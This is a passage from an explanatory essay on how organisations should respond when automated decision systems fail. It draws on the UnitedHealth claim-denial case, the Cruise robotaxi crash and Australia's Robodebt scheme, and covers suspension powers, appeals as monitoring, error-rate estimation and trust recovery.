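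Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any refusal of coverage based on medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such refusal personally. These laws would probably not have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth case, because federal law governs their Medicare plans. They also set no minimum time for the review, so an insurer could comply on paper by having a doctor approve each refusal in seconds.

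### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor collision, but here it added to her injuries. The car probably moved for only a few seconds, too little time for remote staff to intervene.

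Cruise had a video of what had happened and tried to show it to regulators. Fortune (2024) reports that connection problems kept some of them from seeing the dragging, and that Cruise's staff never mentioned it, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". They also showed journalists an incomplete version of the video. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the crash.

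Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found no intent to deceive and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report left out GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the taxi service a month later.

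The crash alone gave regulators a reason to restrict the cars until Cruise had corrected the software. Because of the omissions, regulators also had reason to doubt the company's other safety reports, and correcting the software would not resolve that doubt.

### What to do, and in what order

Suppose the benefits agency from earlier examples discovers that its software misreads one kind of payslip. It should first stop the harm with the narrowest restriction the evidence allows. It can hold every refusal that depends on a payslip reading but let approvals through, so that other claimants still get their money. If it doesn't yet know which cases the fault affects, it should suspend all refusals. It should also stop collecting disputed debts, as the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends.

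Staff should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs the software, because a repair could overwrite the version that investigators need to test. They need to switch off automatic deletion and keep copies of the decision log, the faulty version and internal messages about the problem. The records also have to be easy to retrieve. UnitedHealth missed a court deadline partly because it had to collect records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

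The agency can then search the log for everyone the fault may have affected. Suppose the faulty version refused 40,000 claims, 1,200 of which included that kind of payslip. Officials reread all 1,200 and find 700 wrongful refusals. To check whether the search missed anyone, they also reread 300 random cases from the other 38,800 and find no misread payslips. By the rule of three, the fault could still have affected up to 1% of those cases, or nearly 390 people. The agency should therefore try a second search, for example for claimants whose recorded income fell sharply between two payslips.

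The 700 people should get the missing benefits without having to claim them, because the agency already knows who they are and what it owes. Other losses, such as an eviction, are harder to value. Australia's Robodebt settlement offers a choice between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for many people who had repaid money, and individually assessed payments of up to A$50,000 for personal injury. Fixed payments are quicker but too small for the people who suffered most. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme started.

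People also had to register for this compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people affected by the scheme did so. Information Age puts the number who received debt notices at 526,000. Not all of them were eligible, but a process that depends on registration will probably miss many people who have moved, distrust the agency or can't bring themselves to fill in another form.

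Once the agency confirms the failure, it should tell regulators immediately, even if the search is incomplete. The first message should describe the worst known harm in plain words and list what the agency doesn't yet know. An early admission may increase liability, but Cruise's experience suggests that an incomplete account can do more damage.

Investigators have to explain why the software misread the payslips and, separately, why reviewers let the errors through. If they examine only the software, the next fault may go unnoticed for just as long. They should not report to the people who authorised the system, and they should disclose who pays them.

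The agency should write down the conditions for resuming before it knows whether the repair works. For the payslip fault, it could require the new version to read all 1,200 payslips correctly and reviewers to catch a set proportion of planted misreadings. The system should then restart at an earlier stage, with an official reading every refusal. A pause without such conditions may change nothing. In 2017, the Australian department suspended averaging in some of its reviews for about six months, but the scheme continued for years.

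### Who should be able to suspend the system

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in American public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that whoever oversees a system needs actual power to change, suspend or end its use. In many organisations, only the manager who introduced the system has that power. She may also have to deliver the savings used to justify it, which would give her a reason to keep it running.

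The system is safer if stopping it is easier than restarting it. Any reviewer should be able to hold a case and others like it. A named safety officer, whose pay and promotion don't depend on the system's output, should be able to suspend the whole system the same day without asking permission. Restarting it should require the agreement of both the authoriser and an independent evaluator.

Delays caused by suspending a system are usually easier to put right than thousands of wrongful refusals. But managers may object, with reason, that a nervous officer could halt a useful system over a minor fault and leave claimants waiting. This risk is the reason to allow partial suspensions and to require a second opinion within a few days.

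An outside body should also be able to order a suspension, in case the whole organisation wants to continue. Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but officials withheld the 2014 legal advice and the scheme continued. The royal commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and the government accepted all 56 of its recommendations in full or in principle. Auditing is useful, but an auditor who finds a serious fault still has to persuade someone else to stop the system.

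### Appeals as a form of monitoring

Appeals bring in the person who knows most about the case. A claimant can see at once that the agency has recorded the wrong income, an error a reviewer might never notice. But a successful appeal corrects only one decision unless someone checks whether the same error affected other cases.

Robodebt illustrates this failure. In March 2017, a tribunal ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that a person owed a debt, and told the department to use fortnightly salary records instead. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. Tribunal decisions at this level were not published, so other recipients couldn't rely on them. The royal commission concluded that individual appeals "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. It recommended publishing significant rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

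The share of appeals that succeed, known as the reversal rate, is a poor measure of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 1% of them appeal, and 80 of those 100 win. A critic could put the AI's error rate at 80% by assuming that the 9,900 people who didn't appeal had equally strong cases, while the agency could put it at 0.8% by assuming that all 9,900 refusals were correct. Both assumptions are doubtful, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and many of those who didn't appeal may not have known that they could.

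To estimate the real error rate, the agency has to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. If it rereads 300 and finds 15 wrong, then about 5% of the 9,900 uncontested refusals, or 495, were wrong. Adding the 80 successful appeals gives 575 errors, or about 5.8% of all refusals. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the true figure is probably between 3.6% and 8.8%.

The patients suing UnitedHealth alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90% because more than 90% of appeals succeeded. But they also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the success rate of appeals doesn't establish the error rate across all decisions. Critics of Robodebt made a similar mistake. Officials said that about 80% of the letters sent in late 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. But the 80% included debts calculated by averaging, many of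 which were wrong.

A reversal rate can also fall for good reasons. Suppose the agency replaces a long appeal form with a short one, and the next year 500 people appeal and 200 win. The reversal rate has halved to 40%, but 120 more people have had a wrongful refusal corrected. But a low rate may instead mean that the appeal is itself a formality. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that hearing officers often defer to the system's decision, or have no other criteria by which to judge the case. Claimants often have no lawyer and can't find out how the system works. Some successful appeals depend on evidence that didn't exist when the decision was made, so the log should record why each one succeeded.

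### Whether trust recovers

The forecasting experiments described earlier measured people's confidence in a model soon after they saw it make mistakes, so they can't show whether that confidence later returns. Research on trust between people suggests that it can, but that deception makes recovery much harder. In *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), participants played a repeated money game with a partner who first let them down and then behaved well. Trust recovered after a series of fair rounds, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. When the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and consistently fair behaviour.

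An apology also works better for some failures than for others. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), asked people to judge a job applicant whose former employer had accused her of a tax error. An apology repaired trust better when the error seemed to come from incompetence, and a denial worked better when it seemed dishonest. But when evidence of guilt emerged later, applicants who had apologised were trusted more than those who had denied the accusation. An organisation therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to admit a fault early if its logs will eventually show what happened.

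Machines may have less room for repeated mistakes. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made several errors and responded to each with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. Denials were the least effective, and none of the responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

These experiments used games and simulated tasks with little at stake, and someone who lost her home after a false debt notice may never trust the agency again. They still suggest that a good record after the failure does more to restore trust than an apology alone. An agency can show its record by publishing its error rate and any new faults each month after the restart. It should survey the people it harmed as a separate group, because an average across all claimants could hide their continuing distrust.

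Staff, on the other hand, may regain trust too quickly. Spatola found that people who had come to rely on a system for direct answers were less able to notice its later errors, even obvious ones. A few months without errors after the restart could have the same effect on the agency's reviewers, so managers should keep planting misread payslips among the reviewers' cases long after the software has stopped producing them.
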